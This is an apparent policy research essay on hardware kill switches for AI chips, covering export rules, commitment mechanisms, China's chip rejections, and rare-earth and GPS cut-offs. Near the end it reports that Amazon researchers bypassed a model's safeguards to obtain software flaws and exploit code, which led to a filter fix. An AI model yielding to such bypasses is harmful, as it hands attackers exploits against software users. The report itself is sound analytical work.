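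Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, went further by letting Emirati government agencies and approved companies receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Licence requirements based on who will use the chips, and for what, still apply. Two Emirati AI companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their approval. The department issued the rule without advance notice or public comment, as the law allows, so a later administration could probably withdraw it just as quickly.

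Chavez thinks that breaking such a public promise would hurt Washington, so making it is a way of tying hands. Nobody has yet tested how much it would hurt. The promise covers chips the Emirates have yet to receive, whereas a kill switch would stop chips already in use. Most of the obligations still fall on the Emirates. In November 2026, they joined the United States, Britain and seven other countries in a declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology, as Combs (2026) reports in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*.

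In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a harder case, in which the United States wants rivals to believe it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. They find that sunk costs don't help, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from being trusted than a peaceful one, so it would make the same sacrifice and wait for its chance. A holder that planned to use its switch for blackmail would likewise be willing to pay to install it.

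Two of their other problems also apply to kill switches. First, governments change, so even an honest promise may not bind the next leader. With eight allies, the host has to worry about eight sets of elections, which gives it a strong reason to demand a quorum. Second, power shifts as the host's economy comes to depend more on AI. A holder could then extract more by threatening to turn the AI off, while the penalty for breaking its promise might stay the same.

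Patell and Guest consider deposits more promising. Each holder could place money with a neutral party, which would pay it to the host if a panel found a stop unjustified. If a holder could gain 30 by blackmail and the panel had a 60 per cent chance of ruling against it, the deposit would have to exceed 50 to deter the blackmail. Tripling the gain would triple the required deposit. The panel would also need to be safe from the usurper, or fear of losing the money would discourage justified stops too.

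The strongest assurance makes misuse impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. They say rivals would struggle to verify such a guarantee about American AI systems because they cannot see inside those systems. The host of chips with a kill switch could verify one more easily because it has the chips and can test them. If the chips always allowed certain hospital systems to run, for example, the host's engineers could check this themselves.

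Washington has given one guarantee of this kind. It used to deliberately degrade the civilian signal of its GPS navigation satellites. It stopped in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without that capability, as Chavez recounts. Europe was already building its own system, Galileo, and continued anyway. If hosts of a kill switch behave the same way, holders will have to offer guarantees before the hosts start building compute that no foreigner can stop.

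## Could the host disarm the switch or punish its holder first?

A host can disarm the switch before the holder uses it. It can buy chips without switches, move its data centres home, guard or nationalise them, or demand that the holder give up control. All these steps lower the switch's persistence, which gives the holder less reason to save it for later.

None of the steps is certain to defeat every kind of switch, and all have ordinary uses.

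| Step | What it can defeat | What it leaves in place | Ordinary reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying from other chipmakers | Switches in the old maker's chips | Orders to foreign cloud companies | Building a domestic chip industry |
| Moving data centres home | A foreign government unplugging them | Switches in the chips | Jobs and tax revenue |
| Guarding or nationalising sites | Saboteurs, inspectors and orders to the former owner | Switches in the chips | Protection from spies and terrorists |
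| Demanding removal of the switch | Any switch the holder agrees to give up | Any switch the holder keeps secretly | Fear of hackers |

A lawful government might also disarm the switch because it fears a wrongful stop. Suppose such a stop comes at the start of a year and ruins the chips, which otherwise lose their value evenly over five years. In the earlier example, the chance of a wrongful stop was 34 per cent a year if any one of eight allies could stop the compute. At that rate, the host should expect to lose about 66 per cent of what it paid for the chips, so it would gain by paying up to 66 per cent more for chips without a switch. If two allies must agree, the chance falls to 6 per cent a year and the host should pay up to 17 per cent more. If three must agree, it should pay only about 2 per cent more, and few governments would change suppliers for that. These figures leave out the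 harm to hospitals and businesses, which would make a host willing to pay more.

### When disarming is a warning

Someone planning a power grab would want the switch out of the way first, so disarming it could warn the holder. How strong the warning is depends on how often innocent governments do the same thing. Suppose the holder thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the host's leader is planning a grab. If 80 per cent of plotters and 40 per cent of other leaders would move to domestic chips, the chance that a leader who does so is a plotter is

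(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.4) = 0.02.

The holder has learnt very little. But if the host secretly removes the licence checks from chips that the army and police use, the chance of a plot rises from about 1 per cent to 50 per cent. This assumes that half of all plotters would remove the checks, but only one in 200 innocent leaders would.

The holder must then decide whether to use the switch while it still can. Keeping the switch in reserve has no value, because the holder is about to lose it. If stopping a grab is worth 100, the switch has an 80 per cent chance of stopping it and a shutdown means a loss of 20, the holder should act only if it thinks the chance of a grab is at least 25 per cent. Secret changes to the army's chips would meet that standard, but a national chip programme would fall far short of it.

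A patient usurper would disarm the switch slowly and in public, by buying new chips without switches. If the host's compute doubles every nine months and none of the new chips has a switch, after three years the holder can stop only 6 per cent of the total, even if the host keeps every old chip. A treaty could require two years' notice before a host stopped buying chips with switches, and allow the holder to use the switch if the host removed them any faster. This would catch a usurper who rushed, but not one who gave notice and waited.

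### China and the H20 chip

In 2025, China acted on the mere suspicion of a switch. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to comply with American limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, as Tang reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (2025).

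The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology for locating its chips and disabling them remotely. It also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors for remote access or control. Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

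Despite Nvidia's denial, Chinese authorities had by 12 August sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In November, two sources told Reuters that new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). The sources did not know whether the requirement applied nationwide.

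It is hard to tell how much of this came from fear of a switch. The August notices fit that explanation, because they were strongest for government and national security work, where a foreign shutdown would do the most damage. The November order looks more like industrial policy, because it applied to chips from AMD and Intel as well as Nvidia, and depended on who had paid for a data centre rather than on what it did. China had also just gone about three months without H20 sales because of an American export ban, so it already knew that Washington could cut off its chip supply without a hidden switch.

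China then turned away the more powerful H200, which Washington had approved for export around the new year. In January 2026, Chinese customs told border officials not to let the chip in, and the government told technology companies to buy it only if absolutely necessary, according to All About Industries' *H200 in China*. Beijing later wanted Chinese companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations, while American rules let them use the chips only inside China, Tom's Hardware reported. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping the H200 to China despite American approval, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

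Estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market differ widely. In late 2025, Nvidia put it at zero, down from 95 per cent in 2022, while Tom's Hardware has reported just under 60 per cent. In the same report, Tom's Hardware put Chinese data-centre chips five to ten years behind those of Nvidia and AMD. If that is right, China is accepting much worse chips to depend less on the United States.

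Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress in December 2026 that banning all chip sales to China would push it to build up its own chip industry. Nvidia has a financial interest in that argument, and China's behaviour only partly supports it. China was already rejecting chips that the United States had agreed to sell, so continued sales would not necessarily have kept it dependent.

### Would other buyers stay away?

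RAND and the Center for a New American Security, both American research organisations, had proposed chips that run only with a renewable licence. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* (2024), Castro argued that customers would fear a sudden shutdown by the American government, and that even close allies might find this risk hard to accept. Castro also argued that the extra cost would make American chips less competitive. Washington itself had raised concerns that China could remotely disable port cranes and internet-connected cars in the United States, so Castro thought it should expect other countries to react the same way to American chips.

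NVIDIA cites the Clipper Chip as a precedent. The US National Security Agency introduced it in 1993 to encrypt communications while still letting the government read them. Researchers found serious flaws, and NVIDIA maintains that the existence of a government backdoor was itself enough to undermine users' confidence. But users might be less worried by a switch that could only stop a chip, not read private messages, and whose use their own government had agreed to in a treaty.

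Nobody has tested Castro's prediction directly, because switches inside AI chips are still only designs. Evidence from related cases is mixed. China turned away from chips that it only suspected of having a switch, but the United Arab Emirates accepted continuous tracking in return for American chips. Nvidia now requires cloud companies in many countries to prove where their chips are. China may have responded differently from the Emirates largely because it has large chipmakers of its own.

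European governments have had similar worries about the F-35, an American fighter jet that many of them fly. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman explains that rumours of a kill switch in the jet were false, but that its users depend on maintenance, software updates and intelligence that Washington can block. Reducing such dependence is slow. Europe committed €43 billion to raising its share of world chip manufacturing from 10 to 20 per cent by 2030, but Kellerman cites estimates that it will reach only 11.7 per cent. A host that distrusts a switch may therefore have to live with it for years, although Kellerman expects American control over chips to fade if China develops good alternatives.

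### Keeping data centres at home

On 20 November 2026, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. He presented it as a way to stay ahead of China in AI and keep jobs in the United States (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). Mollman does not report fear of a foreign shutdown as one of his reasons. Trump added that he had not yet told his own officials about the idea.

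When Trump threatened to tax US companies that build data centres abroad, his one example was a company that wanted to build in Finland, where Google had announced a €13 billion investment in September. None of the White House's releases that day set out a policy, Stan reported in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (2026). The threat still created uncertainty for $153 billion of planned data centres in the Gulf, according to MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026).

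If such a tax kept data centres at home, it would reduce the allies' power over American AI, whatever its purpose. In MacAskill's plan, half of the compute is outside the United States, where the allies could unplug it. If only a tenth were abroad, the United States would keep 90 per cent after the allies unplugged the rest. The allies would then have to rely on the switches in American data centres. A president who wanted jobs and one who wanted to escape foreign control could both support the tax, so the allies could infer almost nothing about a president's motive from the policy alone.

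### Punishing the holder

A host can also leave the switch in place and threaten to punish the holder for using it. In the earlier example of a president who cancels elections, the holder gained 50 on average by acting and lost 20, so an expected punishment above 30 would deter it. If the president could retaliate only after surviving the shutdown, which had a 50 per cent chance, the punishment would have to be above 60. A president who could retaliate within hours, before anyone knew whether the coup had failed, would need to threaten only half as much.

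The best available evidence on whether a smaller ally can stand up to the United States comes from a dispute over chipmaking machines. From 2022 to 2024, Washington pressed the Netherlands to stop the Dutch company ASML from selling immersion lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, to China. ASML's only competitor in these machines is Nikon, and it has no competitor in the more advanced machines needed to make the best chips.

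In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan uses the dispute to test whether controlling a vital product gives a middle-sized country leverage. Dylan chose this case because a country that controls ASML should have leverage if any middle-sized country does. Dylan, a Harvard scholar who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former officials from both governments.

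The United States could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start. The rule lets it control goods that foreign companies make with American technology, and one former American official described it as a "pistol on the table". The Americans said they held back mainly because they valued their alliances. They were also somewhat concerned that foreign companies would remove American parts from their products. No former American official cited the risk of Dutch retaliation.

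The Dutch seem to have won some concessions. Washington put controls on its own equipment makers first, in October 2022, and called them a "down payment". ASML kept shipping machines to China for months after the two governments reached a deal in January 2023, and China's share of the company's sales doubled to 29 per cent that year. But Dylan found that the governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Netherlands revoked some of ASML's licences in January 2024 after American complaints.

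Dylan's explanation is that ASML also depends on the United States. It makes its most advanced machines under an American licence, and their light source comes from San Diego. If the Dutch had withheld machines, they would have wrecked ASML's business, and Washington could have retaliated through finance or defence. Dylan concludes that a middle-sized country has leverage only under three conditions:

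1. The larger power cannot easily replace what the country controls.
2. The larger power would lose more from a cut-off than the country would.
3. The country can withstand retaliation for as long as the dispute requires.

Allies with a switch over American compute might meet the first two conditions during a coup. A usurper could not replace the country's chips in a week, and a shutdown would probably hurt the United States more than its allies, though many allied companies also use American data centres. The third condition is harder to meet, because the United States could impose tariffs or withdraw military protection. The allies would not have to hold out for long if the coup failed within days, but they might face years of retaliation if it succeeded.

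A single case is limited evidence, and Dylan's essay, a preview of a longer paper, doesn't give the number of interviewees. The American officials had got most of what they wanted in the talks, and they may have played down Dutch influence when recalling them. Nothing in Dylan's account suggests that the Dutch openly threatened to withhold machines, so the interviews can't show how Washington would have responded to such a threat. If ASML depends on American technology as heavily as Dylan argues, a country with a more independent supplier might have more influence than the Netherlands did.

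### The Pentagon's label for Anthropic

In March 2026, the American government punished a domestic supplier that had limited how the government could use its AI. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic said the department would deal only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use", TechInformed reported. On 5 March, the department announced that it had designated Anthropic and its products a supply chain risk, according to Fortune (2026).

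No American company had received that label before. Quartz (2026) notes that the two laws behind it were meant to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries. The administration complained that Anthropic's two exceptions amounted to making military policy in place of the government, according to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026). Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also accused the company of endangering national security.

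The two sides disagreed about how broadly the punishment applied. Hegseth had written in February that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the label covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts, and that the company would challenge the label in court. Anthropic had already said that no punishment would change its position on the two exceptions.

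By June, the dispute was easing in parts of the government, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). In November, Trump said he had a lot of respect for Amodei, Stan reported.

Unlike Anthropic, a foreign holder could not expect an American court to protect it from tariffs or the loss of an alliance. But a switch meant to stop power grabs would limit the host in similar ways, since mass surveillance of citizens could help a leader keep power unlawfully. The administration insisted that it wanted only lawful uses, yet it still treated Anthropic's limits as an intrusion on its authority. A lawful government might therefore object to a foreign switch as strongly as a usurper would.

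### When the host wants the switch

ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC can reportedly remotely disable chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invades. TechRadar's *Taiwan chip companies can turn off manufacturing if Chinese troops show up* attributes this to Bloomberg, and adds that American officials had raised concerns about the safety of Taiwan's chip factories.

The holders and the lawful host want the same thing here. Taiwan's government would presumably rather lose the machines for a time than let an invader use them, so it has little reason to remove the switch. It might also want to keep the switch after it has been used, because a country that had just driven out an invader would fear another attack. The single-use claim is therefore much weaker in this case, although this is only an inference from each side's interests, since nobody has used the switch.

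A president planning a self-coup already leads the government that chooses the host's chips and decides whether to stay in its treaties, whereas an invader cannot change what Taiwan buys before invading. A lawful government worried about a future self-coup could pass a law requiring a two-thirds vote of the legislature to remove the switch. Removing it without that vote would then be illegal, and would warn the holder much more clearly than a change of chip supplier would.

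## Did earlier cut-offs lose their force after one use?

The closest evidence is by analogy, from governments that cut foreigners off from other things they depended on. China has done this with rare earths and the United States with advanced chips. Fear of losing American satellite navigation led other countries to build their own systems.

### Rare earths in 2010

Manufacturers need several of the 17 rare earth metals for the strong magnets in car motors, wind turbines and missiles. In September 2010, a Chinese trawler collided with a Japanese patrol ship near disputed islands, and Japan detained the captain. Two weeks later, China stopped exporting rare earths to Japan. China controlled 97 per cent of the world's exports, and Japan bought half of that supply. Axelrod and Iliev recount that Japan released the captain within three days, but China waited two months before it let shipments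 resume.

China never admitted a political purpose, so it is reasonable to question, as the title of *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan* does, whether there was a ban. ChinaTalk's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* gathers evidence that the halt was real. A rare-earth executive in China reported that customs officials had ordered a stop to exports until 29 September, and all 31 trading firms that answered a Japanese government survey had met obstacles. The halt's effect is harder to determine, because few factories could have run out of material in three days and China had also detained four employees of a Japanese company.

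Axelrod and Iliev think China used up a lasting source of power for too small a gain. Its export halt was so obvious that importing countries "took effective measures to end their total dependence on Chinese exports", and China could not coerce them in the same way again.

For some years, events fitted this verdict. Alabaster (2010) reported in *China restarts rare earth shipments to Japan* that the Japanese conglomerate Sojitz announced a major supply deal with an Australian miner as news came that shipments had resumed. Japan's trade ministry put together a package of just over $1 billion to make the country less vulnerable, according to Khaleej Times (2026). As part of its response, Japan invested $250 million in the Australian producer Lynas in 2011. Manufacturers also found ways to use less, and Japan's total demand for rare earths fell by 30 per cent, the International Energy Agency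 (IEA) reported in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*.

The island dispute flared up again in 2012, but China had not repeated the halt as of October, according to Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012). It may have expected less from a second one. *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions* treats the 2010 embargo as a best case for effective sanctions, yet finds that market adjustments limited the economic harm to the target. The restrictions may even have helped foreign manufacturers by pushing them to develop better technology, according to *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*.

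### The same lever in 2025

In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Most were heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium, which keeps magnets working at high temperatures. Exports fell sharply for two months, and some carmakers in several countries temporarily cut production or closed plants. Suzuki stopped making its Swift model, according to *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan*, published by the American research organisation CSIS.

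In October, China added five more elements to its export controls and announced that it would also control foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, China suspended the October controls for a year. Washington made concessions too, including a one-year suspension of a rule that extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, records that China kept the April controls but gave selected exporters general licences. On 9 November 2026, China extended the suspension by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

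So cutting off supply worked again after 15 years, and against a stronger opponent. Other countries had reduced their dependence on China for mining, but much less for the later stages of production.

| Measure | Earlier | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of rare-earth mining | 97% (2010) | 69% (2025) |
| China's share of permanent-magnet production | About 50% (2005) | 94% (2024) |
| Japan's rare-earth imports that come from China | 82% (2010) | 60–70% (early 2026) |

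China also refined 91 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, so a new mine in Australia or California did little for a buyer unless someone outside China could process the ore. The IEA found that this concentration fell modestly in 2025 because of new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia.

The figures for Japan come from Ifri-CIGS (2012) and RSIS (2026). RSIS, a Singapore research institute, adds that Japan gets almost all its heavy rare earths from China. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China's latest rare earth export restrictions* puts China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports at 80 per cent, which would mean the share has barely changed since 2010. Some of Japan's other supplies also depend on China. About a third of its rare-earth metals come from Vietnam, but CSIS points out that the three countries' mining and processing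 industries are closely linked.

### Japan's second cut-off

In November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. From December, China almost completely stopped sending Japan dysprosium, terbium, yttrium oxide and the chipmaking metal gallium, according to Reuters' *China squeezes Japan over rare earths in repeat of 2010 showdown* (2026). A customer of Shin-Etsu told Reuters that the company had stopped taking new orders for magnets containing dysprosium.

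Japan was better prepared than in 2010, because it had built stockpiles and its manufacturers had cut their use of heavy rare earths. It had also helped pay for Lynas, the only commercial producer of separated dysprosium and terbium outside China. But Lynas made 8 tons of the two metals in the first quarter of 2026, while China had sent Japan about 14 tons a month in 2024. In March, Lynas agreed to reserve 75 per cent of its heavy rare-earth output for Japan, Caixin Global (2026) reported. At the first-quarter rate, that is about 2 tons a month, or one seventh of the Chinese supply Japan had lost.

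The shortage grew during the year. Japan imported 82 per cent less dysprosium raw material in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Japanese figures reported by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026). Finished magnets still arrived in normal quantities in the spring, but shipments in July were half those of a year earlier (News On Japan, *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*). By October, Japan had only a few months' stock of yttrium, which cost $9 a kilogram in China and more than $1,150 elsewhere, according to Naumova (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing the Financial Times.

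In June, Takaichi was still refusing China's demand to retract the remark, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). In 2010, Japan had given way in three days. Stockpiles may explain some of the difference, but releasing a trawler captain is also easier than having a prime minister publicly withdraw a statement on national defence. The second cut-off shows that China could still harm Japan by restricting exports, but it doesn't show that China could still win concessions.

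### Was 2010 too early?

Axelrod and Iliev were right that total dependence ended, but China lost much less power than they expected. Its share of mining fell from 97 to 69 per cent in 15 years, or about 2 per cent a year. If its power shrank at that rate, the lever's survival after use would be about 0.98. In their formula, with stakes of 1 to 32 and a lever that would last for ever if unused, the best threshold for using it then falls from 32 to 2. On that basis, China might have been right to use the lever in the dispute over a trawler captain. However, market share is only a rough measure of power, and the lever was probably weaker just after 2010 than the long-run average suggests.

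China's leverage over rare earths survived mainly because its exports became cheap again. Molycorp, which had reopened America's only large rare-earth mine, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 after prices collapsed. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) finds that refineries outside the leading producing countries cost between 20 and over 150 per cent more to build and 50 per cent more to run. Someone has to keep paying that difference even in years without a supply disruption. Tripling the price of rare earths would add just 0.1 per cent to the price of a car, but a parts maker that pays extra for safer supplies can still lose its contracts to one that doesn't.

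China also became more selective. In 2026, it restricted Japan's supplies of heavy rare earths and some forms of tungsten most tightly, while light rare earths kept arriving without major disruption. *Divide and Rule* (Evenett, 2026) reports that in the six months after the Trump–Xi agreement, China shipped more rare-earth magnets to the world than in any of the previous four years, though it distributed them unevenly. Countries that still get their magnets have less reason to help pay for alternatives. A kill-switch holder who throttled only some of a host's chips might likewise provoke less rebuilding than one who stopped them all.

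### American chips and China

The United States has restricted China's access to chips several times since 2019. In May 2019, it barred American companies from supplying the Chinese technology company Huawei without a licence. In 2020, it extended the ban to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, so Huawei lost its main chipmaker, TSMC. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021.

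About three years after TSMC stopped deliveries, Huawei released the Mate60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor made in China. By 2024, Huawei's revenue was within 4 per cent of its 2020 peak. The cut-off did severe damage for a few years, then lost much of its force, at least for phones.

The United States meanwhile used the same power more widely. In October 2022, it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China, and it tightened the rules a year later. The ban on Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 was at least the fifth use of this power in six years. Each time, China was still buying something it could not easily replace.

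After 2022, the restrictions were meant mainly to slow China down, so they should be judged by how far behind it remains. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each had matched an Nvidia H100, the total would have been less than a week of worldwide sales, based on Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. Tom's Hardware estimated that China lags five to ten years in quality, which suggests that it has not yet produced an equal replacement after seven years of restrictions.

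The gap between Chinese and American AI models is much smaller than the gap between the two countries' chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but argues that better algorithms and smuggling have helped them work around the shortage. It cites DeepSeek, which managed memory better and trained on synthetic data to release a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. A host under a partial shutdown could use the same methods to do more with the chips it had left.

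Software is a smaller obstacle to replacing Nvidia's chips than it may seem. Many developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which makes switching to other chips hard. But Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* points out that Anthropic has moved most of its computing from Nvidia to other chips, and that Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed itself. Both companies did so without a government telling them to. Making enough good chips will take China longer, and in 2024 it put about $47 billion into a third round of its state chip fund.

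By 2026, the American threat to cut off chips had weakened in a different way, because China was turning away H200 chips that Washington had approved for sale. A threat to stop selling a chip has little effect on a government that no longer wants its companies to buy it. China had also gained leverage from its supply of rare-earth magnets. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over the magnets.

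Just Security compares an AI chip to a generator. The manufacturer can refuse to sell another, but it doesn't control what the owner does with one that is already running. An electricity company, by contrast, can cut off a customer at any time. A kill switch would give its holder that same ability, and the host would have to find replacements after its chips had stopped working.

### Satellite navigation

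GPS is closer to a kill switch, because the United States can degrade the service for people who already own receivers. Until May 2000, it deliberately made the civilian signal inaccurate by up to about 100 metres. It never openly cut off an ally. Two claims that it denied service to other countries come from those countries themselves. Indian accounts say Washington refused to give India GPS data during the 1999 war with Pakistan, and Chinese accounts blame a loss of GPS for missiles that went astray near Taiwan in 1996.

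The possibility of losing access to GPS was enough to make China, the European Union and India build their own satellite navigation systems, even though Washington had given up degrading the civilian signal. China launched its first navigation satellites in 2000 and completed a worldwide system, BeiDou, in 2020. The European Union approved the development of Galileo in 2002 and began services in 2016, at a cost of roughly €10 billion. India completed a seven-satellite regional system in 2016, though several of the satellites' clocks later failed.

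Most phones now use several satellite navigation systems at once. When a technical fault took Galileo out of service for about a week in July 2019, most users noticed nothing because their phones switched to other satellites. An American shutdown of civilian GPS would do much less harm to China or Europe now than it would have in 2000.

Satellite navigation is evidence against the part of the single-use claim that says an unused switch lasts. The United States lost most of its power over foreign users without publicly cutting them off. But the loss was slow enough that a holder in the same position would have had well over a decade to use its switch.

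### How long a replacement takes

| What the target had to replace | Time | Known costs | The lever in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese rare earths | Unfinished after 16 years | About $60 billion more over the next decade | Strong for heavy rare earths |
| Huawei's phone chips | About 3 years for a usable substitute | Over a quarter of Huawei's revenue in 2021 | Weak |
| American AI chips in China | Unfinished after 4 years | $47 billion for one round of the state chip fund | Weakening |
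| GPS | 14 years for Galileo, 20 for BeiDou | About €10 billion for Galileo | Weak against countries with their own systems |

The IEA estimates that suppliers other than China would need $60 billion of investment to meet demand for magnet rare earths outside China. That is less than 1 per cent of the value of the yearly production at risk, yet existing plants and their planned expansions would meet well below 20 per cent of projected magnet demand outside China in 2035. Even at this low cost, dependence is hard to end quickly because factories also need special equipment and skilled workers, and only one company outside China supplies the equipment for one important magnet-making process.

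Military demand also made a difference, because governments paid for satellites their armed forces needed, whether or not the service ever made money. Japan left more of the work to companies, which had to compete with Chinese prices. If an army or police force relied on AI compute, its government would probably pay for it as governments did for satellites.

How quickly a host could escape a kill switch depends on what it would have to replace. A small country that had to build its own chip industry would face a harder task than China does, with far less money, so the holder could expect its power to last for many years after the first use. The United States, the host in MacAskill's plan, already designs the best chips, so it would only have to order them without the switch. Those chips would probably cost less, whereas rare earths from outside China cost more.

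China's share of rare-earth mining fell by about 2 per cent a year, but a holder's share of a host's compute would fall by 60 per cent in the first year if the host's total compute doubled every nine months and the new chips had no switches. China's continued leverage is therefore good evidence that a switch can keep its force after use if its holder controls the supply of new chips, but weak evidence for American allies who don't.

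### From export bans to kill switches

China can stop rare earth exports at its own ports, where Japan has no power to release them. GPS satellites are similarly out of reach of the countries that rely on them. A kill switch would be inside the host's own data centres, where the host could attack it, so it could fail sooner than either of these cut-offs did.

A supply cut-off also gives the target time. Mitsubishi Motors said in February 2026 that it had enough rare earths to last until the middle of the year, and companies with stocks can look for other suppliers while their factories keep running. Chips with a kill switch would stop as soon as their licences expired, including those in hospitals and banks. That speed would make the switch useful in a coup, but it might also frighten the host into replacing its chips far faster than Japan replaced Chinese dysprosium.

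None of these cut-offs was meant to stop a power grab. China wanted the release of a captain, lower tariffs and silence about Taiwan, while the United States wanted to hold back a rival. Each target still had the same government afterwards, and that government had good reason to resent the cut-off. The record therefore contains no example of a lawful government that returned to power with the help of a foreign cut-off and then had to decide whether to let the foreign state keep the ability to impose another.

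## What did the June 2026 cut-off of US AI models do to trust?

In June 2026, the United States cut foreigners off from two leading American AI models for 18 days. No government has come closer to using a foreign kill switch over AI, but the episode is only an analogy, because the order blocked access to the models without shutting down the computers, the United States held the switch, and the order had nothing to do with a power grab. The episode can still help test the second premise of the single-use claim, that using a switch ends the other side's cooperation.

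### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked most help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

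Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for all customers, Americans included. Its other models stayed available, as the company noted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

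In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reason was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government had learnt that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

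Access returned in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but left Fable 5 blocked (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The partners were more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). On 30 June, a third letter from Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

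By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government early access to its most capable new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for the government's own research.

### An untested legal power

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed letter", a notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds for the order. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that could end up with foreign military intelligence.

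The department had never used the first power. It had published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, and Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority.

Withdrawing the order probably left that argument unsettled. In a letter of 3 August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) were still asking which legal authorities the administration meant to use for such restrictions. A government that bases its kill switch on a new reading of the law could lose the switch in its own courts, however its allies react. The US government avoided that risk by ending the cut-off quickly, so it could try the same method again.

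### Was it aimed at allies?

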